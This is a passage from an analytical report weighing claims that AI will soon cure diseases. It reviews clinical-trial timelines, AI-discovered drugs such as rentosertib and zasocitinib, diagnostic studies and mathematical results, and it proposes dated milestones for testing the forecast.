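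Some of the time spent on trials goes to logistics rather than waiting for biology. IQVIA attributes slow development to slow enrollment and gaps between trials, as well as the length of the trials themselves, and the IQVIA Institute found that the gaps had grown by three months. AI could help match patients with trials and prepare the paperwork, but simpler reforms could also save time. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* examines a trial design for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that combines phases 2 and 3 and tests several drugs using shared clinics. The paper assumes this trial takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate phases. The design needs no AI and would save 3.6 years, nearly as much as making discovery ten times faster. However, the ALS trial follows each patient for only six months, so the saving would be smaller for diseases that progress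 more slowly.

### Raising the success rate

Suppose AI leaves every stage as slow as before but picks better drugs. If ten drugs enter trials and each has a 10% chance of reaching patients, about one will. If the chance is 30%, about three will. The number of new drugs triples, but the first still takes 12.5 years.

That understates the benefit, because patients with a given disease are waiting for the first drug that works. Suppose researchers start developing one new drug for the disease each year, each drug takes 12.5 years, and the results are independent. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, the first success will come, on average, 21.5 years from the start. If each has a 50% chance, the average falls to 13.5 years. Better choices would therefore save eight years, compared with four and a half from faster discovery, though they could not cut the wait below the 12.5 years it takes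 to develop a drug. Kazimi also argues, from experience, that better decisions may matter more than speed, because most of the risk lies in the later stages.

How much AI raises the approval rate depends on which failures it prevents. Raising the phase 1 pass rate from 52% to 90% would increase the overall chance of approval from about 8% to 14%, and doubling the phase 2 rate would increase it to 16%. Drugs usually fail in phase 1 because they are unsafe or poorly tolerated. In phase 2, the usual reason is that the drug doesn't help patients enough, often because its target was wrong. Early results from AI-designed drugs suggest more improvement in phase 1 than in phase 2.

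### Making drugs work better

As a rule, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter.

If half of patients with a particular cancer survive for five years, a trial of a drug that raises survival to 60% needs about 775 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug raises survival to 70%, twice the improvement, the trial needs about 190. At 20 new patients a month, recruitment would take about nine months instead of 39. But researchers would still have to follow the last patient for five years, so the trial would shrink from a little over eight years to just under six.

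The saving would be much larger if doctors could see the result after three months, as they can with hepatitis C. The trial would then take about 12 months instead of 42. Some cancers fall in between. If most patients die within a year, researchers can show in about that time that a very good drug lengthens lives, and they can stop the trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. They would need longer to find out whether the survivors were cured.

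Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If about 95 people take a drug, there is only a 9% chance that even one of them will have a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators may accept the risk of missing such a side effect in a drug for a deadly cancer, but they should be much less willing to accept it in a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's.

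### Why Amodei expects a large speed-up

In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, made well before clinical trials, and that better thinkers would make them sooner. He points out that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were also scrappy or neglected, so a shortage of money was probably not the main obstacle. The pioneers of mRNA vaccines, for example, struggled for years to get support.

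He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another. If so, millions of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once, though each experiment would still take weeks or months.

Amodei blames much of the delay in trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects AI to produce drugs that work much better. Over time, he also expects it to find ways around the slow steps, such as cell experiments or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people.

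This case is stronger than the slogan about curing cancer suggests, and it allows for limits on what intelligence can do. Amodei writes that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and that researchers should ask what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He accepts that some delays are "irreducible".

His evidence about past discoveries is weaker than it looks, though. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money, equipment and talented students, which help them make another. CRISPR, his main example of a missed opportunity, also took less time than he implies. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987 but did not know what it was for. Experiments confirmed only in 2007 that it was part of an immune system, and by 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues had reprogrammed that system to cut DNA where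 they chose. Better thinkers might have sped up every step, but much of the 25 years was spent finding out what the system did, partly by waiting for more genomes to compare it with.

### Missing rules, poor data and misleading mice

Javorsky (2026) replies in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that AI does best where the rules are complete or the data are plentiful, and that biology has neither. A chess program can play itself millions of times because the rules are fully known, but nobody has a similar list of rules for the human body. Javorsky says that simulating one week of one person's biology from physics alone would take the age of the universe, even with the whole Earth covered in AI chips.

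That calculation rules out a method AI researchers don't need, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating every atom as it folds. But a model that can't work from first principles has to learn from measurements, so Javorsky's argument depends on her complaint about the data. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and by her account up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. The exact share is uncertain, but the problem is real. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that when a large replication project repeated 50 experiments from 23 influential cancer papers, the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original.

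Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a well-known blog about the drug industry, has made similar complaints for years. Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, wanted drug research to progress as quickly as computer chips. In Kazimi's retelling, Lowe replied that people designed chips and know how they work, whereas biology is the product of billions of years of evolution. According to Transformer, Lowe has also written that drug researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can.

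Lowe thinks AI helps least with the problems drug researchers most need to solve. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), he said AI would not soon solve the problems of choosing targets and predicting which drugs will be toxic in people. Javorsky, however, told the Center for Humane Technology that AI is doing "a great job" at predicting toxicity. They may mean different kinds of toxicity. AI can learn to recognize familiar dangers, but harms that nobody has seen before are much harder to predict. One familiar danger is that a drug will block hERG, a channel that helps keep the heartbeat regular. Kazimi writes that his team built a model in nine days to help fix a hERG problem in one of its drugs.

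Researchers can't make up for missing human data by testing more animals. Javorsky says 97% of mouse cures fail in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews treatments for sudden injuries in rats and mice. Of the 83 drug therapies that went on to human trials, only three clearly succeeded, meaning that regulators approved a new drug for that injury. Another four succeeded with caveats, and many of the rest were drugs that regulators had approved for something else. An AI that searched for better ways to cure mice could therefore produce many drugs that don't work in people.

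Amodei responds that AI could also collect the data, using laboratory robots. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with much laboratory work because it requires small decisions based on faint signals. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on an experiment that failed for six months because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film. Better robots may solve such problems within the decade, but they can't remove another obstacle in Kimmel's field, aging research, where measuring a monkey's lifespan requires waiting until it dies.

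### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold's training data came from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had stored well over 100,000 measured protein shapes since the 1970s. The model also gets clues about a protein's shape by comparing it with its relatives in other species. If two building blocks tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

Researchers could also check the predictions fairly, without waiting for a patient to get better. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

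Some medical problems have the same advantages, but many of the most important ones don't:

| Problem | Data | Answer wanted | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on a scan | Many scans with known outcomes | Cancer or no cancer | Weeks, or a few years for missed cancers |
| Finding a molecule that kills a germ | Compounds already tested on it | Whether the germ stops growing | About a day |
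| Predicting known kinds of toxicity | Large libraries of past compounds | A particular harm | Days in cells, longer in people |
| Choosing a target for Alzheimer's | Incomplete and conflicting | Unclear, since the cause is in dispute | Years |
| Predicting which tumors will resist a drug | A few samples from each patient | Which cells will survive and spread | Months to years |

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model on about 2,300 compounds, and it picked out halicin, an antibiotic that killed resistant bacteria and cured infections in mice. Halicin still isn't available to patients. Javorsky blames the poor economics of antibiotics rather than the science, but halicin also hasn't been proven in people, so the science could be an obstacle too.

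Problems can also move up the table when someone collects the data. Javorsky praises UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades using blood tests, scans and genetic data. Researchers now use it to look for signs of Alzheimer's years before symptoms appear. An AI can learn from those decades of records in days. This supports Javorsky's call for more public data, and it also means that AI can start learning about slow diseases without another 20 years of data collection.

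### What the Covid vaccines could and couldn't hurry

Amodei cites the mRNA Covid vaccines, which he says were approved in nine months, as evidence that trials go much faster when a treatment works very well. He thinks even nine months was too slow and that two would arguably have been enough. Javorsky considers Covid a poor comparison for cancer.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine three days later, so better AI could have saved at most a day or two on the design. Moderna gave the first volunteer an injection on March 16. The large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines began in late July, and the FDA authorized both for emergency use in December. Amodei's nine months roughly match the time from the first injection to authorization, and full approval came later.

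Several steps went faster than usual. Companies overlapped their trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived, and volunteers were easy to find. But the companies still had to wait three or four weeks between doses, then for an immune response, and then for enough people to catch the virus. A two-month human trial would have left only a few weeks for that last step. Researchers could have saved time by deliberately infecting volunteers, but that raises ethical problems, and results from young, healthy volunteers would have revealed little about how well the vaccines protected the elderly.

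Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but its trial still needed more than 43,000 participants because infections were rare. In the main analysis, there were 162 cases in the placebo group, fewer than 1% of the people in it, and eight in the vaccinated group. Enrolling so many people meant that enough cases appeared within about three and a half months. Recruiting more people speeds up a trial when researchers are waiting for a rare event that can happen at any time, but not when they are waiting for each patient's disease to progress. A trial of whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75 would take 25 years even with a million volunteers.

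Javorsky made much the same point when she told the Center for Humane Technology that people exposed to Covid show symptoms within 7 to 10 days, while most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's need to follow patients for five or six years. Trials in some fast-growing cancers need less time than that, but her figure is about right for many prevention trials. She also points out that scientists had worked on mRNA technology for more than a decade before the pandemic. Amodei could fairly answer that he expects AI to speed up this kind of early research.

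### Disagreements of fact and of degree

Public data conflict with two of Javorsky's claims. She writes that FDA approvals have been flat for decades, but approvals per year have roughly doubled since the 2000s. She also writes that the rapid growth of medical knowledge has not significantly reduced cancer mortality, but the American cancer death rate has fallen by a third since 1991. Her best example of slow progress is esophageal cancer, which killed her father. Five-year survival was 20% when he fell ill in 2011 and is 21.9% now.

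She also cites an estimate that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, which began as a forecast in a 2011 article. At that pace, knowledge would grow 32-fold in a year, so the figure can only refer to the volume of information. It is not evidence that there is more medical understanding than people can use.

A harder question is whether good ideas are scarce. Javorsky says there are already more scientists than laboratories can support, while Amodei thinks exceptional ones are scarce. Both may be right, since a laboratory with too many applicants could still run the wrong experiments. Marcus thinks better algorithms would help more than Javorsky expects. Funders could test this by giving similar laboratories equal budgets, letting AI choose the experiments in half of them, and comparing the results after a few years.

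On most other points the two sides differ only in degree. Amodei accepts that some experiments cannot be hurried. Lowe calls himself "a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist" about AI. Javorsky says that nobody can compress time, but has a plan to "collapse decade-long trials into years" by finding surrogate endpoints that doctors can trust. Javorsky calls finding them the most valuable technical problem in medicine, and Amodei wants AI to work on it.

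How many diseases will get such shortcuts, and how soon, is still disputed. Amodei writes that AI-designed treatments will still need "a few tries" in people. If discovery takes half a year and trials take one year, three tries in a row would take four and a half years, well within his decade. If trials and review take 7.5 years, three tries would take 24 years, or somewhat less if the failures ended early. One-year trials are plausible for many infections and for some of the deadliest cancers. For preventing Alzheimer's, one-year trials would require a surrogate endpoint that nobody has yet validated, and without one a decade allows at most one try.

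## What AI has delivered in medicine and science so far

The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. In August, Transformer had also found no drug on the market that anyone had labeled AI-discovered. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib may win approval in March 2027, but the research chief of the company that discovered it doesn't want to call it the first AI drug.

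### How many AI-discovered drugs are in trials

The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so counts of AI-discovered drugs depend on each counter's definition and on what companies say about themselves. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, cites a study from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that found 117 "AI-enabled" treatments had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had finished phase 1 and only eight had finished phase 2, though finishing a phase doesn't mean the treatment succeeded in it. The trade outlet Medspark counted more than 173 programs in early 2026.

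At least three of these drugs have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it:

| Drug | Disease | Stage in November 2026 | What AI did | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Helped to assess 13,000 compounds against a known target | March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials, 786 patients planned in each | Improved an antibody against a known target | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
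| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3, about 320 patients | Picked the target and designed the molecule | October 2029 |

Only rentosertib qualifies if AI has to find both the target and the molecule, but all three qualify if any substantial help with the molecule is enough.

### Success rates in phases 1 and 2

The most widely quoted success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a Boston Consulting Group study of companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of their molecules had finished phase 1 and 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is 88%, compared with historical rates of 40% to 65%. Ten molecules had finished phase 2, and four had succeeded.

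The phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If each molecule had the 52% chance of success that BIO found for ordinary drugs, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. But selection could explain part of the result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less common. A new version of a familiar kind of drug should pass phase 1 more often, whether or not AI designed it. Companies also choose which results to publish and which molecules to describe as AI-discovered.

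The phase 2 result is very weak evidence because, with only ten drugs, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The historical average is also uncertain, since the study put it at about 40% and BIO puts it at 29%. Even at 29%, ten ordinary drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time, so the study doesn't show that AI did better than usual.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the two numbers together to mean that AI has become good at designing molecules, which phase 1 mainly tests, but has not yet proved better than people at choosing targets, which matters most in phase 2. The data fit this interpretation, but ten drugs are too few to confirm it.

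The 2026 cancer-meeting study has a larger sample, but the figures IntuitionLabs gives from it are for completed trials, whether or not they succeeded. The study also found fewer drugs that had completed phase 2 than the Boston study did more than two years earlier, so the two must define the category differently.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and makes it hard to breathe, and most patients die within about five years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to search gene activity data for a protein that might drive the scarring. It identified TNIK, which a lead investigator in Insilico's trial says nobody had linked to fibrosis before.

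Generative AI then proposed molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the system searched for molecules that would form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein and had a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, then tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

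Xu and colleagues reported the first trial in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 people at Chinese hospitals to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. An increase would be remarkable, because untreated patients typically lose around 200 milliliters a year and existing drugs only slow the loss.

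But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. The true average change could plausibly have been a gain of anywhere from 11 to 186 milliliters at the highest dose, and anything from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo. These ranges overlap, so the drug may have done much less than the averages suggest. Some patients also stopped taking it because of liver problems or diarrhea.

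Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in its phase 3 trial. The trial is to treat about 320 people for a year at 47 Chinese centers, so an approval based on it would probably come first in China.

Insilico would probably have taken longer to reach human trials without AI. *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to phase 1 at three to six years, and Insilico has said it took under 30 months, which is at least six months faster and perhaps three and a half years faster. If the phase 3 results arrive on schedule, testing in people will have taken nearly eight years.

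It matters more whether anyone would have tried TNIK without AI. If rentosertib works, AI may deserve credit for a treatment that would otherwise have come much later or never. Patients would still have had other new options, however. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced that admilparant, a pill with a different target, had slowed the loss of lung capacity in a trial of about 1,255 people (Johnson, *ALOFT-IPF*, 2026). Only the lower of its two doses clearly worked, which is a reason for caution about rentosertib, because it looked best at its highest dose in a far smaller trial.

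### Zasocitinib

The psoriasis pill has much stronger evidence behind it. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on signals that cause inflammation. Takeda, a Japanese drugmaker, bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. The two main phase 3 trials had 693 and 1,108 patients, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA gave the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

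Zasocitinib treats psoriasis but doesn't cure it, and it isn't the first drug of its kind. The FDA approved a rival TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, in September 2022, so patients would have had such a drug anyway. Campbell's *EADV 2026* (2026) describes a head-to-head trial in which 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Zasocitinib probably did better because it blocks TYK2 more fully. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes a model in which it blocks an estimated 91% of the protein's activity over a day, compared with 24% for the standard dose of deucravacitinib.

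Some of that improvement is due to AI, but nobody knows how much. Nimbus assessed its 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics simulations, which calculate from known forces how tightly a molecule will bind. Chemists have used such simulations for decades. Nimbus had also been working on TYK2 for a decade, according to BioPharma Dive, and identified the compound in 2020. BioSpace describes the drug as "designed with AI", but Nimbus's research head, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". He had a commercial reason to accept the label, which makes his reluctance more believable.

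If the FDA approves the pill in March, people will probably call it the first approved AI drug. The approval would be good evidence that computational chemistry can improve on an existing medicine, but little evidence of whether AI can find a treatment where none exists.

### Isomorphic Labs' missing trials

Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is a useful test because he made a short-range forecast about it. In 2025 he said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). He later said he "misspoke" and had meant tests that come before human trials (Quartz, 2026).

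In November Isomorphic Labs raised another $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, but it did not name its first drug candidate or say when a patient would receive it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The new deadline is less than four weeks away.

Even with the delay, Isomorphic isn't unusually slow. It began in 2021, and in the cancer-meeting study the median AI drug company took 6.5 years from founding to its first phase 1 trial. Its software also seems to be improving. On the hardest test cases, it correctly predicted where a small molecule would sit on a protein about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3. But Hassabis's forecast was at least a year too early, even though his own company largely controls the timing, which is a reason to allow extra time for his forecasts about the end of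 disease.

### Drugs that failed

BenevolentAI, a British company, used AI to choose the target of BEN-2293, an eczema cream. In a trial of 91 adults, the cream was safe but did not significantly reduce itching or inflammation. After the result in April 2023, the company cut about 180 jobs. The trial fits the pattern suggested by the Boston study's numbers, in which a drug is safe but has the wrong target.

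Recursion, an American company, had a less clear result with REC-994, a drug for clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Half of the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, compared with 28% on placebo. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion ended the program in May 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week results may also fail to hold up over a longer period.

The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took less than 12 months to discover instead of the usual four and a half years. Its developers dropped it after phase 1, although it appeared safe, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that business reasons often contribute to such decisions. In 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after it killed two patients in phase 1, so a good average record in that phase doesn't guarantee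 that any one drug is safe.

Most drugs fail, so these cases aren't evidence that AI makes drugs worse, but a fast start to development doesn't help patients if the drug doesn't work.

### What would have happened without AI?

The best evidence that AI has already helped to save lives comes from baricitinib, an arthritis pill that AI did not discover but helped to repurpose for Covid. In February 2020, BenevolentAI's researchers used its software to search for existing medicines that might help against the disease, and they suggested baricitinib in *The Lancet*. In the British RECOVERY trial, 513 of the 4,148 hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 546 of the 4,008 who got only usual care. That is about one fewer death for every 80 patients. The FDA approved baricitinib for patients hospitalized with Covid in May 2022.

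Even here, AI's share of the credit is uncertain. Doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs, including close relatives of baricitinib, so someone would probably have tested baricitinib eventually. If AI brought the trials forward by a few months during the pandemic, it may still have saved many lives.

AI deserves only part of the credit in each of these cases, because people chose the disease, ran the experiments and paid for the trials. Lloyd Price, the adviser on digital health mergers, told Axios that drug discovery is "a team sport, and AI is just a player on the field". The work might still have failed without AI. Its credit should depend on the difference it made, and estimating that requires some idea of what people would have done on their own.

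One way to judge what AI contributed to a drug is to compare it with a rival, such as deucravacitinib. A company could run a better test by having its chemists write down which molecules they would choose before they see the AI's suggestions, then testing both lists. Few companies have a reason to publish the result. They gain more from an AI label that investors like, and they have latitude in how they apply it. Insilico calls its study the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, though Generate Biomedicines had started phase 3 of its AI-improved asthma antibody nine months earlier.

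All the drugs in these examples came from specialized systems rather than frontier models. Insilico chose rentosertib in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Moderna's cancer vaccine intismeran also relies on specialized algorithms. The record so far is therefore evidence about an older and narrower technology than the one Amodei has in mind.

### Diagnosis

AI has better results in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates general-purpose language models. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,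 MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but patients would probably gain less than it suggests. A generalist puzzled by a case would normally consult a specialist. Simulated patients also answer every question, and each case has a known diagnosis. A correct diagnosis helps most when doctors can offer a good treatment, so better diagnosis could reduce deaths without producing any new cures.

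A Swedish trial of breast screening provides more direct evidence because it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without help from AI. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The group screened without AI shows what would have happened otherwise, a comparison the drug cases lack. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

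### A general model in the laboratory

One of the clearest laboratory-confirmed findings from a general model concerns liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, asked Google's AI co-scientist, which is built on its Gemini model, to suggest drugs that might reduce it. The system proposed three types of drug that change which genes are active. Peltz's team tested these and two drugs he had picked himself on tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the AI's three suggestions reduced the scarring, but neither of Peltz's did. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already sold to treat a rare type of lymphoma.

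This experiment is unusually informative about AI's contribution because it recorded what an expert would have chosen, although five drugs is a very small sample. It is also unclear how original the idea was. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotech company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that researchers already knew these drugs could reduce scarring. The AI may mainly have been good at finding and weighing published evidence, which would still be valuable, since Peltz had access to the same papers and chose differently.

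Nobody has shown that vorinostat, the drug in a 2025 AI finding on liver scarring, helps patients with the condition. Claude's discovery of a CRISPR-like enzyme system is newer and possibly more original, but the system's function is still unknown. Both findings are a long way from a cure, though the liver result came from a model much weaker than today's best.

### What success in mathematics predicts for medicine

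AI has moved much faster in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The analysis found no evidence that AI does only the easier kinds of mathematical work, such as searching for a counterexample to disprove a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

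These results seriously weaken one argument for doubting that AI will cure diseases, which is that it can only rearrange what people already know. They also support Amodei's view that very capable thinkers can be scarce even in a field full of clever people. Thousands of mathematicians had known about these problems for years, and many of the problems needed only more thinking to solve.

A mathematician who has a correct proof has finished, and a computer can quickly check a formal proof line by line. This means an AI can make many wrong attempts without harming anyone. If it produces 1,000 attempts at a theorem and only one is right, the checker rejects the other 999. But if an AI produced 1,000 ideas for treating Alzheimer's and only one was right, testing them all in phase 2 trials, at an average of $59 million each, would cost $59 billion and take years. Thousands of patients would also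 receive drugs that don't work.

Quick checking also helps with training, because developers can run a model through millions of attempts at a problem and score each one as a success or failure. With a model that picks drug targets, they might wait five years for the first reliable result, and it would cover only one target.

Researchers can discard most bad ideas more cheaply by testing them in cells and animals, so the contrast is less extreme in practice, but those tests are far less reliable than a proof checker.

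AI's success in mathematics therefore best predicts its success in the parts of medicine where researchers can check an answer quickly, such as writing software to analyze patient data, finding errors in a trial's statistics, and designing a molecule to fit a protein of known shape. It is a much weaker predictor of whether AI can tell if a drug aimed at a new target will slow Alzheimer's, which takes years to check.

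Optimists can fairly reply that the clinical record lags far behind the technology. The mathematical results come from models built in 2026, while the drugs now in phase 3 come from work done around 2020. The mixed results of those drugs therefore can't show that today's models are bad at biology, and trials offer almost no evidence yet that these models are good at it. If a drug designed by one of these models entered phase 1 tomorrow and moved at the average pace, it would finish phase 2 in late 2032.

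## Milestones that would test the promise

Anyone can check before 2036 whether the promise is on track, because new treatments go through a known series of stages. Counting back from the deadline gives the date by which researchers must finish each stage.

### Counting back from November 2036

Constantin reported that on November 10, 2026, Amodei told investors that cancer and three other kinds of disease would be relics of the past in "less than a decade". To meet this deadline, treatments must get through trials and FDA review by November 2036. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that trials and review take 7 to 8 years. If they take 7.5 years, the decisive treatments must enter human trials by about May 2029.

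Treatments must enter trials even earlier for deaths to fall by the deadline. Doctors need time to adopt a new treatment, and a patient it saves in 2035 might have lived until 2037 without it. Allowing an optimistic two years for both delays moves the date to May 2027, five months from now.

The dates depend heavily on how long trials take:

| Time for trials and review | Latest start for an approval by November 2036 | Latest start for deaths to fall by then |
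|---|---|---|
| 1 year | November 2035 | November 2033 |
| 7.5 years | May 2029 | May 2027 |
| 10.5 years | May 2026 | May 2024 |

The first row uses the one-year trials that Amodei suggested to Dwarkesh Patel and adds no time for review. The last row uses BIO's averages. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) also gives about a decade for trials. At that pace, any drug that helps end cancer by 2036 must already be in trials.

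Amodei's forecast can therefore come true only if trials become much shorter or many excellent drugs enter them in the next two and a half years. Either change would be visible long before 2036.

His 2024 essay suggested picturing 50 advances on the scale of CAR-T, which gives a rough idea of how many drugs would be needed. If ending most cancer took 50 new treatments and 10% of candidates succeeded, 500 candidates would have to enter trials by May 2029. At the 5% success rate typical of cancer drugs, 1,000 would be needed. If AI raised the rate to 50%, 100 would be enough.

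The timeline for Alzheimer's is even tighter. Suppose a phase 3 prevention trial takes two years to recruit healthy volunteers and follows them for five, and review takes another 1.3 years. To meet the 2036 deadline, that trial must start by about July 2028, and the earlier phases take almost six years on average. Unless someone validates a surrogate endpoint, any drug that prevents Alzheimer's by then is probably already in human trials.

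### Early signs, 2027 to 2028

The thresholds in this scorecard are proposals, and Amodei or his critics might prefer others. Both sides should agree on the thresholds before the results arrive. A result between the two levels should not change many people's views.

| Measure, by the end of 2028 | Baseline | Data source | Supports the promise | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered cancer drugs that have entered human trials | About 60 | Trial registries, company disclosures | 250 or more | Fewer than 100 |
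| Phase 2 successes among AI-discovered drugs on a list fixed in advance | 4 of 10, compared with 29% to 40% for ordinary drugs | Trial registries | 18 or more of the first 30 | 12 or fewer of the first 30 |
| Planned length of new phase 3 cancer trials | 3.3 years, the average phase 3 for all diseases | ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal registry | Under 2 years | 3 years or more |

The baseline of 60 is an estimate, roughly half of the 117 AI-enabled treatments that the 2026 cancer-meeting study counted for all diseases. About half of the trials in the earlier Boston study were in cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The thresholds come from the target of 50 treatments, which would require one in five candidates to succeed if there were 250, and more than half if there were fewer than 100.

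For the phase 2 test, someone would publish a list in early 2027 of every AI-discovered drug then in phase 2, along with the endpoint each must meet, so that companies could not later add successes or omit failures. If AI makes no difference and 40% of drugs pass, the chance of 18 or more successes in 30 is only 2%. If AI raises the pass rate to 60%, the chance of 12 or fewer is also 2%. Thirty results are therefore enough to distinguish a 40% pass rate from a 60% one, while ten would be too few, but the thirty may not all arrive by 2028.

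The third measure uses planned dates because IQVIA's ten-year figure will respond too slowly. Many of the drugs behind it entered trials around 2015.

This report doesn't count the FDA's decision on zasocitinib, due in March 2027, as a milestone, because the agency will probably approve the drug whether or not AI can cure diseases.

### Middle signs, 2029 to 2031

| Measure, by the end of 2031 | Baseline | Data source | Supports the promise | Counts against it |
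|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs the FDA has approved | 0 | FDA approval lists, company disclosures | 15 or more | 5 or fewer |
| All new drugs the FDA approves in a year | 46 in 2025 | FDA approval lists | 100 or more | 60 or fewer |
| Time from choosing a target to approval, for the three fastest AI-discovered drugs | About 14 years for an ordinary drug | Company disclosures, FDA | Under 7 years | Over 10 years |
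| First treatments for 20 diseases that have none | 0 of 20 | FDA approval lists | 4 or more, with AI finding the target or molecule | None |

If all 60 AI-enabled treatments that had finished phase 1 passed it, about nine would eventually be approved at BIO's ordinary success rates. Fifteen approvals by 2031 would mean that AI-discovered drugs were succeeding more often, moving faster, or both. The threshold of 100 approvals a year is lenient, because a tenfold speed-up would produce about 500 a year.

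Rentosertib shows how hard the third test is. Insilico seems to have picked the drug's target in 2019 and expects phase 3 results in October 2029. Even if everything goes well, the drug will have taken about 11 years to reach the market.

For the last test, doctors and patient groups should choose the 20 diseases now. Otherwise a company could wait for its drug to succeed and then declare that the disease had been untreatable.

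### Late signs, 2032 to 2036

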